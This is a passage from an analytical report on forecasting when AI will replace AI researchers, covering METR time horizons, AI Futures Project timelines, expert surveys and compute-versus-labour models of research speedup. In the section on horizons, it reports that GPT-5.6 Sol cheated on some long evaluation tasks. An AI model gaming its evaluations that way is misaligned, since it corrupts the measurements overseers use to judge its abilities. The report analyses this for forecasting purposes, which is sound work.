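The agents were weakest at interpreting their results. Fewer than a quarter of their studies reported that the main hypothesis was right, so they weren't simply hiding their failures. But of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Most human researchers learn early in their training that a small experiment can easily miss a real effect, though they sometimes forget it. Agents also mistook thousands of error messages from an overloaded service for a "collapse" in an AI's ability to improve itself.

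### Who made the discovery?

A discovery may not be better evidence of taste than these scores, because it is often unclear what the AI contributed. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

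Both accounts could be true. Claude could have helped by choosing the problem, by testing an idea that people gave it, or by noticing a pattern in their data, and only the first would show that it can choose problems. A full record of what the scientists told Claude would help show which of these it did, but not whether they would soon have reached the same conclusion without it. One test would be to give the same model the same question without the group's findings and see how far it gets.

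Mathematics has similar cases. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark describes a proof whose authors credited Google's Gemini with "very substantial input", a phrase too vague to show what Gemini contributed. He also describes a team that used a Gemini system on about 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which the team considered mildly interesting. This second case is more useful because it includes the failures, but it doesn't test whether the system can choose problems, since Erdős had chosen them.

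### Does progress depend on choosing problems?

The argument that researchers will be hard to replace is that the value of all their other work depends on which problem they choose. On this view, an AI without good judgement about problems would be a capable assistant but couldn't drive progress by itself. Anthropic calls this a natural objection to its own evidence, and admits that it is unclear whether present training methods can produce such judgement. One reason for doubt is that training depends on checkable answers, and it may take years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing.

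Anthropic replies that big ideas matter less than people think. Ideas like the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic co-founder Clark similarly thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. He thinks AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it isn't yet clear how much of the creative research it can automate. He expects even uncreative systems to be able to improve themselves, though more slowly.

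Rare ideas can account for a lot of progress. Suppose ordinary work makes AI training twice as efficient every year, and a big idea every five years makes it ten times as efficient. Over five years, ordinary work contributes five doublings and the big idea about 3.3. Without the big idea, progress would be about 40% slower, even though the idea took almost none of the researchers' time. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends heavily on the real ones.

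Ordinary work also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which fix to try when a larger system breaks. Anthropic's 129 detours all came from investigations of roughly this kind. So if AI research is mostly ordinary work, it requires less strategic taste but just as much tactical taste.

Anthropic also argues that AI would speed up research even if it never developed good taste. If choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does everything else, she could direct twenty times as many projects. In practice, she would run short of computing power and time to understand the results. Her company would still fail the removal test.

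Its last reply is that taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as it did with explaining jokes. Its own next-step study gives some support for this, as does work by Bao and colleagues, who trained a fairly small model on ratings from the scientists in their study. In biology, the model correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two ideas a scientist would consider more novel. For comparison, reviewers of the same conference papers agreed about 61% of the time. This suggests that AI can learn what scientists like. But scientists like ideas that resemble their own, so a model that agreed with them perfectly would also reject any good idea that they would all reject.

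Clark finds it mildly discouraging that people still use a ten-year-old Go move as the example of machine creativity. The program AlphaGo played the famously original move, number 37, against a champion in 2016. OpenAI's ten mathematical proofs from August are newer candidates, but they solved problems that people had already posed.

Better evidence could support either side.

| Test | Result that would suggest people will keep this work | Result that would suggest AI is acquiring judgement |
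|---|---|---|
| Carry out next steps from randomly chosen moments | Researchers' steps keep working better | AI's steps work as well or better |
| Have researchers try ideas from current models | AI's ideas still lose more of their score | AI's ideas hold up as well as people's |
| Let agents choose their own topics for a year | They mostly vary existing tests | Other researchers adopt their methods |
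| Let AI choose experiments with a fixed amount of computing power | Fewer experiments produce something useful | At least as many do |

The second test would be fairly cheap. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and their reviewers $50 a review. At those rates, repeating the study with a current model would cost about $125,000, not counting computing power. Using agents to carry out the ideas would cost less, but then a bad result might reflect poor execution by the agent rather than a bad idea.

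## Forecasting when AI will replace researchers

To estimate when AI will cross the threshold, forecasters usually choose a quantity that has grown steadily, decide what value it must reach, and extend the trend to that value. Epoch AI observes that this method works well enough to be the state of the art, although it usually relies on the quantities that are easiest to measure. Debates about timelines focus mostly on the growth rate, but the choice of target value can also move the date by years.

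### Extending the time-horizon trend

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons, which express AI's abilities as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it can complete. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. Recent estimates put the doubling time at around four months. If a horizon of h hours doubles every d months, the time it takes to reach H hours is

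months = d × log₂(H / h)

A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000, which gives four dates:

| Starting point, May 2026 | Target | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | Work-month | 3.4 | 13.5 | June 2027 |
| 16 hours at 50% success | Work-year | 7.0 | 28 | September 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | Work-month | 5.8 | 23 | April 2028 |
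| 3.1 hours at 80% success | Work-year | 9.3 | 37 | June 2029 |

The dates span two years, even though every row uses the same model and growth rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds more than nine months, and requiring a year's work instead of a month's adds about fourteen.

The growth rate is uncertain too. Over the longer run, horizons have doubled every six to seven months, and METR's original paper extended that slower trend to predict a one-month horizon in 2030. Starting from 16 hours, a doubling time of six and a half months puts the one-month horizon in March 2028 instead of June 2027. Clark reports that Cotra thought it was not unreasonable to expect AI to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. That would require horizons to double roughly every three months from May, whereas the four-month trend reaches only about 60 hours by then.

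METR also has doubts about the starting figure, which was at the limit of what its tasks could measure. According to The Decoder, METR doesn't consider measurements in this range robust enough to extrapolate from, as the table does. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon was 32 hours, both 50% dates should be four months earlier.

The horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next model METR examined, was even harder to estimate. The model cheated on some of the long tasks, and METR (2026) got very different horizons depending on how it scored those attempts. The last column below extends each result from late June 2026 at the four-month rate.

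| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | October 2027 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | November 2026 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Already |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The 80% horizon falls within the range that METR can measure, but it may not be a safer starting point, because it isn't an independent estimate (METR, 2026). METR fits a simple curve to all of a model's results, so if the model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall.

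Even a perfectly measured trend would not settle what a one-month horizon means for a researcher's job. The human times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from people who are new to a project. If the regular staff would be four times as fast, a month of their work corresponds to four months on METR's scale, and reaching it would take two more doublings, or eight more months. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually, so at the same growth rate those tasks would lag by about two years.

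Horizons of a year or more are even harder to interpret. An AI with a three-year horizon might need a manager's usual feedback to complete a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR's author sees no right answer, because none of the tasks involved going back and forth with a person. The author also calls speculation about the effects of such horizons "fraught".

OpenAI's records of its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours in October 2026, doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a work-month in spring 2029, almost two years later than the first date in the table. The OpenAI calculation uses only two points in time, but its tasks are much closer to a researcher's work.

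### How long a horizon is long enough?

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, which it defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition is Cotra's parity test applied to coding.

Until August 2026, the project based its forecasts of this date on time horizons, so its forecasters had to decide what horizon an automated coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo had required an 80% horizon of three years, but in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Presumably he found the model more useful in practice than its measured horizon had led him to expect, which would suggest that full automation also needs a shorter horizon than he had thought.

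That is a reasonable way to learn from experience, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. At one doubling every four months, cutting the requirement to a third makes the date a little over six months earlier. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

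Kokotajlo's date is about a year earlier than the plain extrapolation, which puts a one-year horizon at 80% success in June 2029. One likely reason is that the project's model allows each doubling to come faster than the last. In a simplified version, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it. Then n doublings take

months = 4 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

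Reaching a time horizon of one work-year at 80% success requires 9.3 doublings from May 2026. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (r = 0.9), this takes 25 months, until June 2028. If r is 1.1, it takes 57 months, until early 2031. With r at 0.9, any number of doublings would fit within 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029.

An infinite horizon makes some sense, because an AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length. Growth in horizons would have to speed up at some point before then, but there is very little data on when the speed-up will happen or how sharp it will be. METR's author notes that in the project's full model, changing the parameter that controls the speed-up can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

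### Adding coding speed and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating how capable an automated coder would have to be. It gives the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. Uplift of 1 means no gain, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

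Here u is uplift now, U is the uplift that would correspond to an automated coder, and d is the time uplift minus 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, so the simple model gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The table shows the results of changing one of his estimates at a time, using alternative values that all appear in the project's own discussion.

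| Estimates used | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The required value matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months. But forecasters' estimates of how much AI speeds up coding today differ enough to move the date by more than two and a half years. The low estimate of 1.04 comes from a METR trial that METR thinks was biased downward, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The high estimate comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff.

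Anthropic's surveys also provide much of the evidence for the growth rate. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three and a half doublings. Staff probably overestimate the benefit, but if they always report twice the true gain, the doubling time is unaffected. A bigger problem is that the first figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from comparing different people and different averages. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is much longer than the surveys suggest, partly because he defers to colleagues who think uplift is doubling more slowly.

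A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that no speedup, however large, shows that AI can work without programmers. Someone replied that AI's share of the coding is growing continuously, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing all of it. An uplift of 20 could mean that AI has eliminated 95% of the engineers' work and can't do the remaining 5% at all. The company would then choose to keep its engineers, because without them it couldn't finish any software. Uplift is therefore good evidence of a trend but can't by itself show that a company has reached the milestone.

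The project's remaining method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. To use invented dollar figures, if that guess were $1 trillion a year, a company now at $60 billion would get there in about 19 months at sixfold annual growth, which is in the range the project expects.

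Readers liked this method least. Revenue can rise because more customers adopt the same AI, or because of how customers finance their purchases. It can also lag behind capability if competitors force prices down. The forecasters acknowledge several of these problems and allow for them by choosing growth rates lower than the recent rate of tenfold a year.

All three methods give similar dates, and Kokotajlo takes this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same person chose the inputs for each method and those inputs all feed into one model of how fast AI's capabilities grow. A mistake in that model would affect every date. The forecasters say they tried not to look at results while choosing their inputs, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

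The August post describes the new forecasts as slightly earlier than April's. One reader quoted the project's website as giving a median of October 2027 for the automated coder on the uplift method, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60% probability by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He set both below the model's figures, which seemed overconfident to him. By late November, the AI Futures Project had listed no newer timelines update.

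These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The project clarified this in August, after earlier implying that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. A forecast of when an automated coder will actually appear should therefore be somewhat later, especially after a year in which OpenAI had to shut down part of its training systems.

### A model that never reaches 100%

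METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids time horizons completely. Its author, Thomas Kwa, thinks they are too poorly defined to show whether progress is speeding up. He starts from the share of AI R&D tasks that AI could automate in January 2026, which he puts at between a quarter and a half. He then assumes that this share, f, follows an S-shaped curve:

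f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀/E)^v)

E is "effective compute", the computing power behind the best AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. E₅₀ is the value of E at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation rises after that.

Kwa starts by assuming that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that rate stayed constant and v were in the middle of his range, AI would go from 50% to 90% automation in about two and a half years, to 99% in about five and to 99.9% in nearly eight. The intervals are different in the full model, because growth in computing power slows down while automation speeds up the research. But the last few per cent still make a large difference to the date. The model reaches 99% in 2032 and never reaches 100%, so it can't be used to forecast a date for "full automation".

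Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses and says the work took about 15 hours. He still concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a "wall" or people deliberately slow it down. That is a strong claim to base on a model he can't test against the past, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. His "wall" also includes a scenario that many people consider quite likely, in which growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030 and no new kind of training makes up for it.

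### The same event in two surveys

The wording of the question still matters when experts are asked for a date. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others, randomly chosen from the same group, about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

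*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports survey forecasts of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The forecasts for full automation of labor were later, with a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet its median forecast is 69 years later. The two groups of respondents were random samples, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain the gap. One possible reason is that the group asked about full automation first had to think about particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher. A machine doing a surgeon's job may be much harder to imagine than one doing "every task" in the abstract.

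The survey's 2022 medians were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation of labor. A year later, these forecasts had come forward by 13 and 48 years, but the difference due to wording was still much larger than either change.

Surveys may be an unreliable way to forecast when AI will replace researchers, because the answer can depend on how the question is worded. Asking about every research task might produce a much earlier date than asking about the researcher's job. AI Impacts or another surveyor could reduce this problem by asking the same people both questions and pointing out any contradiction before they settle on an answer.

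### Current forecasts

The most recent forecasts differ as much in the event they predict as in its date. The table adds an interview, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, in which Kokotajlo gives a date for all of AI R&D rather than coding. It also adds a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
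|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A company would "rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for the work | Median mid-2028, as of April |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Same | Median mid-2030, as of April |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | Same | 60% by January 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox | "Full automation of AI R&D" | Median by the end of 2028 |
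| Cotra, Planned Obsolescence | Adequacy: machines alone can "just barely produce output" in AI research | In the next couple of years |
| Cotra | Parity: losing the AI slows AI research more than losing the people | A couple of years after adequacy |
| Cotra | Supremacy: productivity would "actually increase from removing humans" | Within a year of parity |
| Clark | "A frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself" | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
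| Kwa, METR | ">99% automation of AI R&D" | Median 2032 |
| OpenAI | An "automated AI researcher", under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028, as of July |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032, as of July |

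OpenAI's date is a target, so it is better evidence of what the company is trying to do than of what it expects. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AI reaches the threshold this century, which its experts gave an 80% chance. Their answers therefore imply about a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, asks about general AI rather than research. Its "weakly general" system has to complete tasks such as passing a Turing test and playing an old Atari game, and its "general" system must also assemble a model car from instructions. A system might do a researcher's job for years before anyone got it to build the car. According to *Futures of Intelligence*, the forecast dates for the two systems in early 2026 were February 2028 and July 2033. By July 2026, the date for the easier milestone had moved later and the date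 for the harder one had moved earlier, so saying that the site's timelines had become shorter or longer overall would have been wrong.

### Disagreement about progress

Forecasters who use the same definition can still disagree about dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a definition, but their medians in April were two years apart. Their estimates of the doubling time were 4 and 4.5 months. Over the 9.3 doublings in the plain extrapolation, that difference accounts for less than five months of the gap, so other differences must explain the rest. For example, Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and thinks that doing so made his earlier forecasts more accurate. He also suspects that a shortage of good training data will slow progress more than the model assumes.

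Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee share another definition, but their forecasts are much further apart. In Asterisk, they discuss when AI could keep its own population growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it might never happen. They disagree about the abilities of humanoid robots and the importance of unwritten knowledge, and a clearer definition wouldn't settle either question.

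One person with one view of progress can give dates three years apart, depending on the milestone. Cotra forecasts three milestones for AI research, which she calls adequacy, parity and supremacy. If each of her intervals runs to its full length, adequacy comes two years after her post, parity four years after and supremacy five.

Clark's forecast may be compatible with Redwood Research's 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028, although it looks bolder. A model that trains its own successor might do so slowly and at great expense, and the company could still prefer its human researchers. Clark's event is closer to adequacy, which Cotra also expects around that time. His wording also varies. At the start of his essay, the AI only has to be powerful enough that it "could plausibly" build its successor, and a judge could accept that without seeing it happen.

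Clark says what would change his mind, which few forecasters do. If no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency. He holds back from predicting 2027 because he thinks AI research needs some creativity that AI hasn't yet clearly shown. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. If it also matched them on open-ended work, Clark's main reason for caution would be much weaker.

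Some published dates change because forecasters revise their models, without any new definition or new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, in significant part because the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Three months later, new data and revised estimates moved Kokotajlo's median about a year and a half earlier. When a forecast moves, it therefore helps to check whether the cause was new evidence or a change to the model.

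Forecasts about research mostly fall between 2027 and 2032, while the broader surveys extend to mid-century or later. Part of this gap comes from differing definitions, because AI research may be automated well before most other professional work. But I doubt this explains twenty years of the gap. Most forecasters with early dates also expect automated AI research to spread to other work quickly, and the typical expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey evidently doesn't expect that soon. *Futures of Intelligence* cites an analysis that found experts and skilled forecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2022 and 2025. This is a reason to move the later dates earlier, but it's unclear by how much, because benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's performance on real research tasks.

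### Writing a question that can be settled

A forecast is much more useful if people can later agree on whether it came true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define "powerful AI" itself before it could assess Anthropic's prediction. It gave the prediction about a 6% chance under that definition, but Anthropic could reply that it had meant something easier. OpenAI's announcement of its research intern caused a similar problem, because FutureSearch couldn't be sure that the system counted as "autonomous".

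Here is one way to write a question about replacing researchers, using Cotra's limit of a 25% slowdown:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Threshold | At Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, AI working alone for three months makes at least 75% as much progress as the usual teams of people and AI, at no greater total cost |
| Evidence | A public report on at least 20 AI R&D projects, assigned at random to AI or to the usual teams, with budgets, scoring rules and all results |
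| Judge | A majority of three researchers, named in advance and not paid by any AI developer |
| Deadline | The trial ends by December 31, 2028, and the report appears by June 30, 2029 |
| If nobody publishes such a report | The answer is "no" |

"Working alone" would mean that people could set each project's goal at the start and repair broken hardware, but could not look at results or give advice until the three months were over. The trial has to run longer than a few weeks because Cotra expects unaided agents to get stuck within that time. Without the cost condition, a company could pass by spending fifty times as much on the AI projects as on the others.

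Random assignment prevents the company from giving AI only the projects that suit it. The judges would still have to decide whether the scoring rules measured real progress, so they should be independent, and the question should name them before anyone knows the result.

The last row has the largest effect on the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to pass by the deadline. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that a company would run the trial and publish it if its AI could pass, but only a 20% chance if its AI would fail.

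| Rule if nobody publishes | Calculation | Her forecast for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is "no" | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| The question is cancelled | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.6 × 0.2) | 62.5% |

Her actual view of AI is 40%, which differs from both numbers. Under the first rule, she is partly predicting that companies will keep quiet. Under the second, the questions that remain are disproportionately ones where the company had good news. FutureSearch estimates a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its R&D alert thresholds by the end of 2027. That estimate has the same ambiguity, because Google might cross a threshold without reporting it.

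"No" seems the better rule, since letting companies cancel a question by staying silent gives them too much influence over the record. But the forecaster should publish her 40% next to her 20%, along with her guess about how often companies would publish. She could also add an easier question with an earlier deadline, such as whether AI working alone will achieve half the usual progress in a one-month trial by the end of 2027. Redwood Research wanted intermediate predictions like this from Anthropic because they can show that a forecast is going wrong before its final date.

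## Forecasting how much faster research would go

Knowing when AI will replace researchers would not be enough to forecast how much faster research would then go. A laboratory with 100 times as many researchers would probably make progress much less than 100 times as fast, because people may still have to do part of the work, and because AI researchers, like human ones, need computing power for their experiments.

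### The work that stays slow

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time spent on that part, and s is how many times faster that part gets. The table shows the result if AI does its part of a research project 100 times as fast as people did, and if it does that part instantly.

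| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 100 times | No limit |

If people still do 10% of the work, making AI even faster barely speeds up the project. Cutting their share to 1% makes the project more than five times as fast. A forecast therefore depends more on how much of the work AI can't do than on how fast it does the rest.

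The law assumes that each project needs as much of the slow work as before, but it could need less or more. A researcher might spend a day choosing between five experiments because each takes a week to code. If AI can code all five overnight, she may not need to choose. But she would then have to interpret five sets of results and check a lot of code she didn't write.

### Researchers and experimental compute

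Even if AI did all of the researchers' work, a laboratory would still need experimental compute, the computing power it spends on trying out ideas. Economists often describe how two such inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = (w × L^ρ + (1 − w) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, L is the number of researchers (human or AI) and K is experimental compute. All three are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight w reflects how much researchers matter compared with compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^w × K^(1−w).

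If σ is above 1, a laboratory can keep raising its output by adding only researchers. If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling because the extra researchers have to wait for experiments. The table gives research output with 100 times as many researchers and the same amount of compute.

| Weight on researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 4.6 times | 16 times |
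| One half | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 0.7 | 3.3 times | 25 times | 53 times |

Equal weights are a convenient assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7 for technology in general, because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. AI companies spend relatively more on computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which would put an AI company in the top row.

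The elasticity matters even more than the weight. With equal weights, output could be 2 times or 30 times as high, depending on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, even a million times as many researchers wouldn't quite double output.

Progress may rise by less than research output, because researchers working in parallel sometimes find the same things. If progress grew with the square root of output, for example, ten times the output would give about three times the progress. Each new idea may also be harder to find than the last, so a laboratory that starts out ten times as fast might not stay that fast.

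Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times the mental work, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would go between 2 and 20 times as fast, though they were very unsure. With equal weights, those guesses correspond to elasticities between about 0.5 and 0.93, so the researchers seem to have thought of compute as a fairly strict limit. The guesses are weak evidence about the true figure because they come from only five people, whom the interviewers reached through their own contacts.

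### What company records reveal about the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in wages and compute prices between 2014 and 2024. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If companies then use four times as much compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. If they don't change the ratio, it is zero.

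The first estimate was 2.58, which means that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute fairly easily. But as the best AI models get larger, useful experiments may need to get larger too. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. The result was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

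The estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This looks like switching to a cheaper input if we use the price of computing power, but like being unable to do without one that was getting more expensive if we use the price of large experiments.

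Whitfill and Wu could not determine which version is right, and their data were poor. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Nobody had published the companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The fraction is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, although the two figures may define research differently.

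The elasticity largely determines whether AI could improve itself explosively without more hardware. Whitfill and Wu conclude that such an explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require that, as AI improves, ideas get easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have caused one without AI's help.

### How much AI speeds up researchers now

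Uplift is how much more a person produces with AI than without it. It is easier to study because it is already happening. Estimates range from almost no uplift to eightfold, largely because they measure different things.

The highest figure comes from Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

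Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic expects the true uplift that month was somewhat lower. The question covered only projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which excludes new projects that AI makes worth doing. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the time saved was worth much less than four years of an engineer's salary.

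METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work was with AI, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a day, but if her project hardly needs the display, the value of her work barely changes.

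Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who know about earlier research on this kind of overconfidence, reported the lowest gains of any group. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

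METR repeated that trial later in 2025. According to O'Reilly, developers who had taken part in the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result rules out that AI slowed people down. Both estimates are probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR (2026) reports that one developer did none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR considers the result a poor measure of AI's real effect on these developers.

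Company records are also hard to interpret. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company with a "2x" mandate for its developers, who then submitted about 1.8 times as many code changes each. The company merged about the same proportion of changes as before, so most of the extra code reached its products. But it kept up by having people review a smaller share of the changes, 68% instead of 89%, and AI-written changes took about 22% longer from start to finish than comparable ones. The company clearly produced more code, but we can't say how much more it achieved without knowing whether the extra code was any good.

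### From faster coding to faster research

Much of this evidence concerns coding, which is only part of a researcher's job. METR (2026) converts a coding speedup into uplift for the whole job with a version of the constant-elasticity function:

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

U is the researcher's uplift, β is the share of her time that she spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster she now codes. Here σ measures how well extra code can make up for less of her other work. Suppose she spent half her time coding and AI lets her code ten times as fast. If she needs code and other work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), the formula reduces to Amdahl's law and her uplift is 1.8. Her uplift is 3.2 if σ is 1, and 5.5 if σ is 2. METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research, so it tests a range.

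If her company's experimental compute stays fixed, its research speeds up by less than she does. In the earlier function with equal weights, a fourfold uplift for every researcher raises the company's output by 1.6 times at an elasticity of 0.5, 2 times at 1 and 2.25 times at 2. So Anthropic's staff could be right about their fourfold uplift even if the company hasn't reached the doubled rate of progress in its safety policy.

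As with the automated coder, uplift alone can't show whether AI could replace researchers. If people and AI together produce 100, and uplift is four, people alone would produce 25. With that same uplift, AI alone could produce 60, in which case the laboratory would have passed Cotra's test of parity, or zero, in which case it would have failed even her test of adequacy.

One reason for such a gap is that a researcher can ignore bad advice. In Anthropic's study of researchers' detours, its best model usually suggested a better next step than the researcher had taken. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A researcher who can tell good suggestions from bad would therefore gain a lot from this assistant, but a company that let it make every decision would lose many of the good choices its researchers now make.

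### When AI progress would sustain itself

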